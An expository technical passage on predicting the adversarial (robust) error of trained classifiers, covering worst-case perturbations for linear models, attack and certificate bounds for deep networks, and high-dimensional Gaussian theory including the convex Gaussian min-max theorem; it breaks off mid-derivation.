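# Predicting the adversarial error of trained classifiers from high-dimensional theory

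## Robust error and the two ways of finding it

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Machine learning produces such a rule by fitting numbers called weights to examples whose classes are known. The usual measure of a classifier is the share of new inputs it gets wrong. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST collection of digit images, and it got 1.6% of the digits wrong. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a direction computed from the weights, it got 99% wrong, although people can still read the altered digits.

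That second figure is a robust error, the share of fresh inputs that a classifier gets wrong after an adversary has made the worst change allowed by a stated limit. Engineers normally estimate it by training a classifier and then attacking it. Since about 2020, mathematical work has shown that for some models and data distributions, one can instead predict the robust error before training by solving a few equations, provided that the numbers of training examples and features are both large. Whether such predictions can replace attacks depends on what each method provides, and the difference is easiest to see in a classifier simple enough that the worst change has a formula.

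### A linear classifier and its two errors

Let an input be a vector x of d numbers, its features (for an image, the pixel values), and let y be its true class, written +1 or −1. A linear classifier has one weight for each feature, and θ denotes the vector of weights. It computes a score, the inner product

⟨x, θ⟩ = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x_dθ_d,

and its answer is the sign of the score. The signed score y⟨x, θ⟩ is positive exactly when the answer is right.

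Training chooses θ from n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n). Minimizing the number of mistakes is awkward because the count jumps as the weights change. The standard substitute is to minimize the average over the examples of a loss ℓ, a convex and decreasing function of the signed score. Common choices are the logistic loss ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)) and the hinge loss ℓ(t) = max(0, 1 − t). Convexity matters because a convex function has no local minima, other than global ones, where gradient descent could get stuck.

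The adversary may replace x with x + δ if the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Size is measured by an ℓp norm, ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δ_j|^p)^(1/p), so the budget has to be given together with p. For p = 2 the norm is ordinary length, for p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes, and for p = ∞ it is the largest absolute change. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 therefore lets every pixel change by up to 0.25 at the same time.

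With (x, y) a fresh input and its label, the two errors are

standard error = P( y⟨x, θ⟩ ≤ 0 ),

robust error = P( y⟨x + δ, θ⟩ ≤ 0 for some δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε ).

The two errors are equal at ε = 0, and the robust error cannot fall as ε grows. Many papers instead report accuracies, which are one minus these errors.

### The worst perturbation in closed form

Adding δ to the input changes the signed score to y⟨x, θ⟩ + y⟨δ, θ⟩. The adversary has no influence on the first term and wants the second to be as negative as the budget permits. Notice that x has dropped out of this problem. Hölder's inequality bounds what is left:

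|⟨δ, θ⟩| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm is the dual norm of the attack norm. The signed score can therefore fall by at most ε‖θ‖_q, and some perturbation achieves exactly that. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) contains a proof with the explicit maximizer, which for p > 1 gives the perturbation

δ_j = −yε · sign(θ_j) |θ_j|^(q−1) / ‖θ‖_q^(q−1).

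To check it, multiply each δ_j by θ_j and add up: the sum is −yε Σ|θ_j|^q / ‖θ‖_q^(q−1), which equals −yε‖θ‖_q. The size is right too, since (q − 1)p = q makes ‖δ‖_p come out at exactly ε. Hence

the lowest signed score within the budget = y⟨x, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖_q.

For p = 2, the worst perturbation points opposite to the weight vector. For p = ∞, the dual norm is ℓ1, and every feature moves by the full ε in the direction that hurts, as happened to the digits above. For p = 1, the adversary changes only a feature whose weight is largest in absolute value. Suppose θ = (2, −1, 2), ε = 0.3, and an input of class +1 has a score of 1.2. An ℓ∞ adversary lowers the score by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which changes the predicted class. An ℓ2 adversary with the same ε lowers it by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and an ℓ1 adversary by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the prediction stays correct in both cases.

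The ℓ1 norm of the weights is a sum of d terms, which is why it was so easy to make the classifier mislabel the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if the weights have average magnitude m, the ℓ∞ adversary moves the score by εmd. This shift grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε.

An attack on a known linear classifier thus needs no search. Its robust error is simply

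P( y⟨x, θ⟩ ≤ ε‖θ‖_q ),

and to measure it on a test set one computes the signed scores, subtracts the same constant from each and counts those at or below zero. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, state the corresponding condition for a single input: a perturbation that flips the answer exists exactly when ε‖θ‖_q is at least |⟨x, θ⟩|. The vulnerable inputs fill a slab around the boundary between the two answers. Some of them may be inputs whose true class a change of size ε would really alter, and the usual definition of robust error counts these as well.

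The same step simplifies adversarial training, which is training against the adversary: choose the weights that minimize the average loss after each training input has undergone the worst change within a training budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as a min-max problem, with a maximum over perturbations inside a minimum over weights. For a linear classifier the inner maximum disappears. The loss decreases in the signed score, so the worst loss occurs at the lowest signed score, and the problem becomes, as Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, write it, to minimize over θ

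(1/n) Σ ℓ( y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖_q ).

This is still convex, because for each fixed set of perturbations the average loss is convex in θ, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. It resembles ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, but the norm is inside the loss. For the ℓ1 case, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the penalty fades once the classifier gets an example right by a comfortable margin, because the logistic loss is nearly flat there, whereas a penalty added outside the loss keeps shrinking the weights however large the margins are.

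### Deep networks: attacks and certificates

In a network with several layers, the score is a nonlinear function of the input, so x no longer drops out of the adversary's problem. The loss as a function of δ is not concave and has no closed-form maximum. The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* acknowledges that this method converges only to local maxima. There is also little hope of a general exact method. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that finding the exact worst case for a network is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time.

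Attack-based evaluation runs a search of this kind on every test input and counts the inputs for which it finds an altered version that the classifier gets wrong. The altered input proves each success, but a better search might succeed where this one failed, so the resulting figure is a lower bound on the robust error over the test set. Stronger attacks tighten the bound but take more computation, a trade-off that *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) aims to improve.

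A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer on a given input. One simple method, interval bound propagation, starts from the range of values that each feature can take under the budget and computes from it, layer by layer, a range for every unit of the network. If the lowest possible score of the right class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the input is safe. The ranges are too wide, however, since they treat units as if each could reach its extreme independently of the others, and so the method fails on many inputs that are in fact safe. Counting every uncertified input as an error gives an upper bound:

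error under attack ≤ robust error ≤ 1 − certified share of inputs.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes certificates as guarantees for individual inputs under the assumptions of the certification method. Randomized smoothing, a popular method, gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and the guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the classifier.

How far apart the two bounds lie depends heavily on how the network was built. Melis and colleagues tested two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, one of them adversarially trained and the other trained to be easy to certify. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) has figures on the same photographs for a network of another kind, whose layers limit how fast the output can change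 with the input. Both used AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, for the lower bound. Converted from accuracies to errors, the results are these:

| Network | Attack norm and budget | Standard error | Lower bound (attack) | Upper bound (certificate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 26.5% | 58.0% | about 100% |
| Trained for certification | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 46.3% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
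| Layers with limited rate of change | ℓ2, 36/255 | 18.9% | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| The same network | ℓ2, 72/255 | 18.9% | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| The same network | ℓ2, 108/255 | 18.9% | 37.4% | 59.6% |

The bounds nearly determine the robust error of the network trained for certification, though that network has a much higher standard error. For the adversarially trained network, they show only that the robust error is at least 58%. The upper bound of about 100% is rough because it is based on the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. The bounds give no evidence that the true error is close to the attack figure, though most practitioners would assume it is and may well be right. In the last three rows, the gap between the bounds widens from about 6 to 22 percentage points as the budget triples.

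### Predicting an error before training

A linear classifier in hand needs neither bound, since its robust error has a formula. When the law of the data is known as well, even the test set is unnecessary. Suppose that the inputs of class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ. The signed score is then a Gaussian number with mean ⟨μ, θ⟩ and standard deviation ‖Σ^(1/2)θ‖₂, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi obtain, in terms of error,

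robust error = Φ( (ε‖θ‖_q − ⟨μ, θ⟩) / ‖Σ^(1/2)θ‖₂ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies below t. The d weights enter only through three numbers: their inner product with the class mean, their dual norm and the spread of the score.

All this assumes a trained classifier whose weights θ are known. Predicting the error before training is much harder, because the weights will depend on a random draw of training examples and come from a minimization that generally has no explicit solution. The theory has to predict the values of those three numbers.

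Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, show what goes in and what comes out. The inputs to their calculation are the law of the data, the loss, the strength of an ordinary penalty on the weights, the training budget ε_train and the sampling ratio α = n/d, the number of training examples per feature. From these they set up a min-max problem in eight scalar unknowns, whatever the size of the original problem. (The reduction rests on the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which replaces a training problem on Gaussian data by a simpler one with the same limiting value.) For two Gaussian classes and an ℓ∞ adversary, the solution fixes a limiting mean a and a limiting spread b of the signed score, together with the amount w by which an adversary with the training budget lowers it. The prediction is

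robust error at test budget ε → Φ( (w · ε/ε_train − a) / b ).

This is the formula for a known classifier with its three numbers replaced by their limits. The test budget appears only in the numerator, so solving the scalar problem once gives the whole curve of robust error against ε. The approach also works without Gaussian classes. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) draws all inputs from a single Gaussian and labels them with a hidden linear rule. Three numbers are again enough to compute the robust error, each an average over features: the overlap of the learned weights with the rule, the squared length of the weights, and their dual norm. One can compute the limits of all three without solving the training problem.

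A prediction of this kind estimates the robust error itself rather than bounding it from below or above, and it may be too high or too low if the data do not follow the assumed distribution. Unlike the other methods, it provides no altered image to inspect and no guarantee for any particular input.

The arrow in the formula stands for the proportional limit, in which n and d both grow to infinity while α stays fixed. In classical statistics, n grows while d stays constant, so the training data eventually determine every weight, and the effects of limited data and of differences between training sets vanish. With α fixed at, say, 2, there are only two examples per weight, and the learned weights stay noisy however large the problem becomes. The proportional limit is much closer to the situation of a modern classifier, and it preserves the dependence of robust error on the amount of data.

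Noisy weights can have a predictable robust error because the error depends on them only through sums over all d features. In a sum of many small contributions, the fluctuations largely cancel, as they do in the share of heads among many coin tosses. For independent contributions, the relative fluctuation shrinks like 1/√d. Learned weights are not independent, since all of them come from the same examples, so the coin-toss argument is only a guide, and the theorems are needed to prove that the error converges in probability. When n and d are large, two people who draw separate training sets from the same distribution will get quite different weight vectors but almost the same robust error.

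The budget must also change with d for the limit to be informative. If the weights are of comparable size, their ℓ1 norm is of order √d times their ℓ2 norm, while the spread of the score is only of the order of the ℓ2 norm. A fixed ℓ∞ budget would therefore push the robust error to 100% as d grows, whatever the training method. Taheri and colleagues divide their ℓ∞ budgets by √d for this reason. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi instead set ε to a constant multiple of ‖μ‖_p, because an adversary who can add 2μ to an input can move it from one class to the other, and then no classifier does better than guessing.

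The theorems cited here apply in the infinite limit and do not establish how large a real problem must be for their predictions to be accurate. Simulations suggest that it need not be very large. Taheri and colleagues trained classifiers with 200 features by gradient descent, and the measured errors, averaged over 20 independent runs, closely matched the predicted curves.

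## A classifier that averages its training data

For one training rule, the three numbers that fix the robust error of a linear classifier on Gaussian data need nothing beyond the law of large numbers. Let the two classes be equally likely, and let an input of class y be

x = yμ + z,

where the d entries of z are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Every feature then has variance 1 within its class. The length ‖μ‖ (the ℓ2 norm) stays fixed while d grows. The classifier reverses the sign of each training input of class −1 and averages:

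θ = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i.

There is no loss to minimize and no penalty to tune. Since y_i² = 1, substituting x_i = y_iμ + z_i gives θ = μ + (1/n) Σ y_i z_i. The average of n independent standard Gaussian vectors has the same distribution as one such vector divided by √n, and the signs y_i make no difference to that. So

θ = μ + g/√n, with g a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions.

The weights are the true direction plus a little noise in every entry. Expanding the squared length shows how much the noise adds up to:

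‖θ‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2⟨μ, g⟩/√n + ‖g‖²/n.

The product ⟨μ, g⟩ is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation ‖μ‖, so the middle term vanishes as n grows. The last term does not. ‖g‖² is a sum of d independent squares with mean 1, hence ‖g‖²/d tends to 1 and ‖g‖²/n tends to d/n = 1/α. In the same way ⟨μ, θ⟩ = ‖μ‖² + ⟨μ, g⟩/√n tends to ‖μ‖². In short,

‖θ‖² → ‖μ‖² + 1/α and ⟨μ, θ⟩ → ‖μ‖².

The noise lengthens the weight vector without bringing it any closer to μ. An ℓ2 adversary lowers the signed score by ε‖θ‖, and the spread of the score is also ‖θ‖, so the formula for a known classifier becomes

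robust error → Φ( ε − ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + 1/α) ).

Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, prove the same limits for any fixed number of classes, without an adversary. (The expression they print for two opposite means has ‖μ‖ where ‖μ‖² belongs; their general formula just before it agrees with the one above at ε = 0.)

### What each input does to the curve

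For ‖μ‖ = 2 the formula gives these errors:

| α = n/d | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.9% | 18.0% | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 9.9% | 21.5% | 58.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 7.5% | 17.4% | 52.4% |
| unlimited | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 50.0% |

As a function of ε, the robust error is the normal distribution function shifted right by s = ‖μ‖²/√(‖μ‖² + 1/α). It is steepest at ε = s, where it passes 50%. The sampling ratio and the class mean affect the curve only through s, so the standard error, Φ(−s), determines the whole curve. The standard error determines the curve in the same way for every linear classifier on these data under an ℓ2 budget, so if one has a lower standard error than another, it also has a lower robust error at every ε.

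More data raise s towards its upper limit, ‖μ‖. When data are very scarce, s is close to ‖μ‖²√α, so halving the distance between the classes reduces s as much as dividing the size of the training set by sixteen. Scarcity also adds more percentage points of error when there is an adversary. Going from α = 1 to α = 0.25 adds 4.2 points at ε = 0 and 12.4 points at ε = 1, because the adversary's budget moves the error onto the steep part of the curve.

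The adversarial error exceeds 50% in the last column, where ε = ‖μ‖. At that strength the adversary can make the two classes coincide, so every classifier errs on at least half of the inputs. A classifier that always gives the same answer errs on exactly half. The averaging classifier does worse because its answer still depends on the input and on noise in its weights.

That noise is large enough that, at α = 0.25, the weight vectors from two separate training sets are about 60 degrees apart (the cosine of the angle tends to 1/2). The robust error varies far less. When n = d, its limit is 21.5%, and a first-order calculation gives a standard deviation between training sets of about 0.3 percentage points for d = 1,000 and about 0.9 for d = 100.

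When two classes have opposite means of unknown direction, no learning algorithm has a lower standard error in the limit than averaging, so these errors are not high because averaging is a crude rule. Thrampoulidis and colleagues credit that result to earlier work and extend it to any number of equally likely classes whose means point in independent random directions. But in their simulations with nine classes of unequal frequency, averaging did worse than least squares and cross-entropy (the logistic loss for several classes) once there was plenty of training data.

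### Budgets that suit the dimension

An ℓ∞ adversary lowers the signed score by ε‖θ‖₁, and the ℓ1 norm depends on how μ is spread over the features. Suppose first that all entries of μ have the same absolute value, ‖μ‖/√d. Up to sign, each weight is then (‖μ‖ + g_j/√α)/√d. Adding up d absolute values and applying the law of large numbers again gives

‖θ‖₁/√d → A = E|‖μ‖ + G/√α|, with G a standard Gaussian number.

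With an ℓ∞ budget ε = c/√d, the factors of √d cancel, and

robust error → Φ( (cA − ‖μ‖²) / √(‖μ‖² + 1/α) ).

If μ instead has a single nonzero entry, that entry is negligible in the sum and A = √(2/(πα)). The table compares the two cases for ‖μ‖ = 2 and c = 1 with an ℓ2 budget of 1:

| α | Standard error | ℓ∞, signal in one feature | ℓ∞, signal spread evenly | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.9% | 19.8% | 27.8% | 33.9% |
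| 1 | 3.7% | 7.6% | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 16.6% | 17.4% |
| unlimited | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The ℓ∞ errors never exceed the ℓ2 error because a change of at most 1/√d in each feature has ℓ2 length at most 1. Standard error no longer determines robust error, as the middle columns show. When one feature carries all the signal, the adversary gains only from the small weights that the classifier wrongly puts on the useless features, and more data removes these weights. The adversary can weaken a spread-out signal in every feature at once, and no amount of data prevents this.

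A budget of order 1 in ℓ2, or of order 1/√d in ℓ∞, therefore gives an error strictly between the standard error and 100%. A much smaller budget leaves the standard error unchanged in the limit, and a much larger one drives the error to 100%. For a general ℓp attack, the weights have entries of order 1/√d and a dual ℓq norm of order d^(1/q − 1/2), so the budget has to scale like d^(1/2 − 1/q). Vilucchio and colleagues use this scaling for every p above 1, but their features have variance 1/d, so their budgets are smaller by another factor of √d.

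The usual ℓ∞ budget for images is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 on that scale, so the budget is about 0.13 standard deviations. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features, so the natural unit 1/√d is 0.018 and the budget is about seven times that, or c ≈ 7. In the example with the signal spread evenly, this budget would raise the error to practically 100%. Adversarially trained networks do much better than that on real photographs, so independent pixels with ‖μ‖ = 2 are a poor model of real photographs. One reason is that neighbouring pixels vary together. For a weight vector that follows this shared variation, the natural spread of the score can grow like √d, which makes a change of 0.13 standard deviations per pixel fairly mild.

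### Sample sizes: bounds and exact values

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) introduced the Gaussian model to this field in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* to study how much data robustness needs. An adversarially trained network had fitted its CIFAR-10 training images fully, even under attack, but its robust error on test images was 53%. They suspected a shortage of data and looked for a model in which they could prove it.

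They used two Gaussian classes with a mean vector of length √d and noise of standard deviation σ up to a constant times d^(1/4). At that noise level, one training example is enough for a standard error of 1%. In the units used above, ‖μ‖ = √d/σ and α = 1/d, and s tends to the constant √d/σ², which is why one example can be enough. For an ℓ∞ budget ε that is at most 1/4 and not too small, they showed that the averaging classifier reaches a robust error of 1% with a constant times ε²√d examples. They also proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, any learner, linear or not, has an expected robust error of almost one half.

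The proof of that limit constructs an adversary for a mean vector drawn at random from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, a learner's best estimate of the mean vector is the sample average shrunk toward zero. The adversary subtracts this estimate from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. If no entry of the estimate exceeds ε in magnitude, the change is within the budget, and the altered inputs have the same distribution in both classes, given the training data. The limit contains a logarithm because the largest of the estimate's d Gaussian entries must be small.

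The extra factor of √d comes from the data distribution, not from robustness itself. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that take only the values +1 and −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and with this nonlinear step one example is again enough. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, adding a similar rounding layer substantially reduced the number of examples that networks needed.

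A sample-complexity bound of this sort gives a rate of growth, but its constants can be far from the truth at a particular size. For d = 3,072 and ε = 1/4, the explicit version for averaging requires σ of at most 0.23 and 222 examples. At that noise level one example is more than enough, as the less simplified theorem behind the bound also implies. The formula with A, whose derivation works here too, shows a gap between standard and robust error at higher noise. If the mean vector has entries ±1 and σ = 4.5, one example gives a standard error of about 0.4% and a robust error of about 40%, while four examples bring the robust error below 1%. The formula also gives the rate ε²√d, because for small ε the robust error exceeds 50% unless n is greater than roughly (2/π)ε²σ², and σ² is proportional to √d. However, the formula applies only to averaging, while the lower bound covers all learning rules.

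Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, brought bounds closer to exact values. They allow any covariance Σ and any attack norm, and they measure the excess robust error, which is the learned classifier's robust error minus that of the best classifier that knows μ and Σ. Let r/2 be the distance, measured relative to Σ, from μ to the nearest point within the attack budget. The best possible robust error is Φ(−r/2). They constructed an efficient estimator whose excess is at most of order r·e^(−r²/8)·d/n, and they proved that no estimator can improve on this over all such problems, up to lower-order terms in r.

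Their quantity r makes the pattern in the ℓ∞ table precise. With ε = 6/√d, a mean of length 6 spread evenly over the features has r = 0, so no classifier has lower robust error than random guessing. If the mean has the same length but lies entirely in one feature, the best robust error tends to Φ(−6), about one in a billion, as d grows. Without an adversary, the best error is Φ(−6) in both cases.

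For an ℓ2 budget one can set their rate beside the exact curve. When α is large, the averaging formula exceeds its unlimited-data value by approximately

e^(−r²/8) / (2√(2π) ‖μ‖ α), with r/2 = ‖μ‖ − ε,

which has the same exponential and the same d/n, now with its constant. For ‖μ‖ = 2 and ε = 1, this gives 1.5 points at α = 4, as does the exact formula. At α = 0.25 it gives 24 points when the true excess is 18, because the rate describes only the approach to unlimited data.

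Under an ℓ∞ budget, the adversarial error of averaging can stay above the optimum even with unlimited data, because its weights tend to μ whereas the best robust weights tend to μ − v. Dan and colleagues simulated a case with 50 features, ε = 0.1 and a mean of 0.1 in every feature but the first, where it is larger. The adversary can cancel the mean in every feature but the first, so a robust classifier should ignore those features, but averaging still gives them weight. If the first mean is 0.6, the formula gives an error of 37.2% for averaging with unlimited data, compared with an optimum of 30.9%.

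### Why logistic and hinge training resist the same treatment

Everything above relied on having the weights as an explicit sum of independent terms. Training with a loss ℓ and a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² also produces a weighted sum of the training examples. Mai and Liao (2019), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, obtain it by setting the gradient to zero:

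λθ = (1/n) Σ c_i y_i x_i, with c_i = −ℓ′( y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ ).

For the logistic loss, c_i is close to 1 for an example that the classifier gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one that it gets right by a wide margin. For the hinge loss, c_i is 1 when the example's signed score is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1. With both losses, the coefficients depend on θ, and θ depends on all the coefficients. The noise z_i in an example therefore influences that example's c_i, so the noise no longer averages out as an independent Gaussian vector, and the law of large numbers does not apply directly.

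As λ grows, θ shrinks to zero and all the c_i approach the same value, −ℓ′(0). The weights then point in the same direction as the plain average, so averaging is the limit of logistic or hinge training under a very strong penalty. When the features have identity covariance, such a penalty is also the best choice for standard error, as Mai and Liao show for smooth losses.

For a finite penalty, they resolve this circular dependence by considering the signed score an example would have received if it had been left out of training. That score has the same Gaussian distribution as the score of a fresh input, and c_i is a fixed function of it. The mean and variance of the score depend on averages of c_i, which leaves a small set of equations for a few constants. These equations generally have no explicit solution but are easy to solve numerically. With 300 features and 900 examples, the predicted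 standard error of logistic training nearly matched the average of 500 runs. *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) gives a rigorous analysis that includes the hinge loss. Adversarial training is harder to analyze because the dual norm ε‖θ‖_q enters every signed score and therefore every coefficient.

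## The convex Gaussian min-max theorem applied to adversarial training

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, as well as Taheri and colleagues, analyzed adversarial training with the convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT). The theorem replaces the n × d matrix of random numbers in the training problem with only n + d random numbers and leaves the minimum nearly unchanged. Unlike Mai and Liao, they did not follow individual examples.

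### Two problems with the same value

Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016), in *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, state the theorem as follows. Let G be an n × d matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let g and h be independent standard Gaussian vectors with n and d entries. The vector w ranges over a closed and bounded set in d dimensions, u over a closed and bounded set in n dimensions, and ψ is any continuous function of the two. The primary and the auxiliary problem are

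V_pri = min over w, max over u of { uᵀGw + ψ(w, u) },

V_aux = min over w, max over u of { ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw + ψ(w, u) }.

For every number c,

P(V_pri < c) ≤ 2 P(V_aux ≤ c).

This is Gordon's inequality, and it needs no convexity. If in addition both sets are convex and ψ is convex in w and concave in u, the reverse inequality also holds:

P(V_pri > c) ≤ 2 P(V_aux ≥ c).

Suppose V_aux is almost certain to lie near some number v. Then V_pri is unlikely to fall much below v, by Gordon's inequality, or to rise much above v, by the reverse inequality. Finding the limit of the auxiliary value therefore also gives the limit of the primary value.

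A small case shows how much easier the auxiliary problem is. Let w and u range over all vectors of length 1 and set ψ = 0. The maximum of uᵀGw over u is the length of Gw, so V_pri is the smallest factor by which G stretches any vector. In the auxiliary problem the best u points along g and the best w points against h, which gives V_aux = ‖g‖ − ‖h‖, or about √n − √d. For n = 400 and d = 100 the matrix has 40,000 random entries, and Gordon's inequality shows that it is unlikely to shrink any vector's length to much less than 10 times the original. (The unit vectors do not form a convex set, so the reverse inequality does not apply here, although the value 10 is in fact accurate.)

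### Why the inequalities hold

Gordon's inequality comes from comparing correlations. Add to uᵀGw the term γ‖w‖‖u‖, where γ is one more standard Gaussian number. The sum has the same variance as ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw for every choice of w and u. Between the choices (w, u) and (w′, u′), however, its covariance is larger by

(‖w‖‖w′‖ − ⟨w, w′⟩) (‖u‖‖u′‖ − ⟨u, u′⟩),

which is never negative and is zero when w = w′. The values of the primary expression at different w thus move together more closely, and the minimum over w has less chance of finding an exceptionally low one. The factor 2 is the price of getting rid of γ: the added term lowers the primary value only when γ is negative, which happens half the time.

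The reverse inequality follows from exchanging the minimum and the maximum in the primary problem, which the convexity conditions allow without changing its value. Then −V_pri is a minimum over u of a maximum over w, so Gordon's inequality bounds it from below, which bounds V_pri from above. This upper bound is the auxiliary problem with the maximum outside and the minimum inside. A max-min never exceeds the corresponding min-max, so V_aux is also an upper bound. The auxiliary problem itself is usually not convex, because ‖w‖gᵀu is concave in w whenever gᵀu is negative.

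Robust error depends on the weights that achieve the minimum, so knowing the minimum value is not enough. Let S be an open set of vectors w with some property, such as a length within 0.01 of a predicted value. If the auxiliary problem restricted to w outside S has a strictly larger limiting value than V_aux, then the minimizer of the primary problem lies in S with probability tending to 1. This follows from Gordon's inequality, which holds even though the outside of S is seldom convex, and which implies that the primary value outside S cannot be much lower than the auxiliary value there. The unrestricted primary value is close to V_aux and hence lower, so no vector outside S can achieve it. The result also has a finite-size version. Suppose the two limits differ by at least 3η, and that each of the following holds with probability at least 1 − p: the unrestricted auxiliary value is less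 than its limit plus η, and the restricted auxiliary value is greater than its limit minus η. Then the minimizer lies in S with probability at least 1 − 4p.

Yehoram Gordon published his comparison result in the 1980s, and others later used it to count the measurements needed to recover a sparse signal. Thrampoulidis and colleagues credit the idea of adding convexity to Mihailo Stojnic's 2013 analysis of the LASSO, which is least squares with a limit on the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi turned the idea into a general theorem in 2015. The 2016 paper extended the statement about minimizers and applied the theorem to regression with any convex loss and penalty. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019) applied it to a classifier, but still without an adversary.

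### From adversarial training to the auxiliary problem

Take the two Gaussian classes of the previous section, x = yμ + z with independent standard noise in every feature, and an adversary with an ℓ2 budget ε during training. Solving the inner maximum as before leaves the problem of minimizing over θ

(1/n) Σ ℓ( y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖ ).

The signed score is y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ = ⟨μ, θ⟩ + y_i⟨z_i, θ⟩. Let Z be the matrix whose i-th row is y_i z_i. The n signed scores are then the entries of Zθ, each plus the constant ⟨μ, θ⟩. The entries of Z are independent standard Gaussian variables, because reversing the sign of a Gaussian noise vector doesn't change its distribution.

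The matrix Z is still inside the loss, where the theorem cannot reach it. To get it out, write the loss through its convex conjugate ℓ*(u), the maximum over t of ut − ℓ(t). A convex loss can be recovered from its conjugate:

ℓ(t) = max over u of { ut − ℓ*(u) },

and the maximizing u is the slope of the loss at t. For the hinge loss, ℓ*(u) = u when u lies between −1 and 0 and is infinite otherwise. With one variable u_i for each training example, the problem becomes

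min over θ, max over u of (1/n) { uᵀZθ + (⟨μ, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖) Σu_i − Σℓ*(u_i) }.

This has the form of the primary problem, with θ in the role of w. (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi reach an equivalent form by introducing a variable and a Lagrange multiplier for each signed score.) The remaining terms are concave in u. They are convex in θ only because the loss is decreasing. Its slopes, and therefore all the u_i, are then at most zero, which makes −ε‖θ‖Σu_i a nonnegative multiple of a norm. The theorem also requires bounded sets. For the hinge and logistic losses, each u_i lies between −1 and 0. If the minimizer stays bounded as n and d grow, one can also bound θ loosely enough that the solution does not change.

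We next separate the component of θ along the signal μ from the rest by writing θ = mμ/‖μ‖ + θ⊥, where θ⊥ is perpendicular to μ and has length r. Then Zθ = m z₀ + Zθ⊥, where z₀ = Zμ/‖μ‖ is a standard Gaussian vector. The vector z₀ is independent of Zθ⊥ because the components of Gaussian noise in perpendicular directions are independent. This split is mostly a convenience for two Gaussian classes, but it is necessary when a hidden linear rule produces the labels, because the labels then depend on the inputs' components along the signal.

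Now apply the theorem to the part with θ⊥, replacing uᵀZθ⊥ by r gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀθ⊥. With b = √(m² + r²) for the length of θ, the auxiliary problem is

min over θ, max over u of (1/n) { Σ u_i(‖μ‖m − εb + m z₀ᵢ + r gᵢ) + ‖u‖hᵀθ⊥ − Σℓ*(u_i) }.

### Reducing the vectors to scalars

The objective now depends on the direction of θ⊥ only through hᵀθ⊥, which is multiplied by ‖u‖ ≥ 0. A smaller hᵀθ⊥ gives a smaller objective for every u, so the best θ⊥ points opposite to h, which gives hᵀθ⊥ = −r‖h‖. This reduces the minimization over d weights to one over two scalars, m and r.

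The vector u takes one more step, because the term −r‖h‖‖u‖ ties its entries together. For any nonzero vector,

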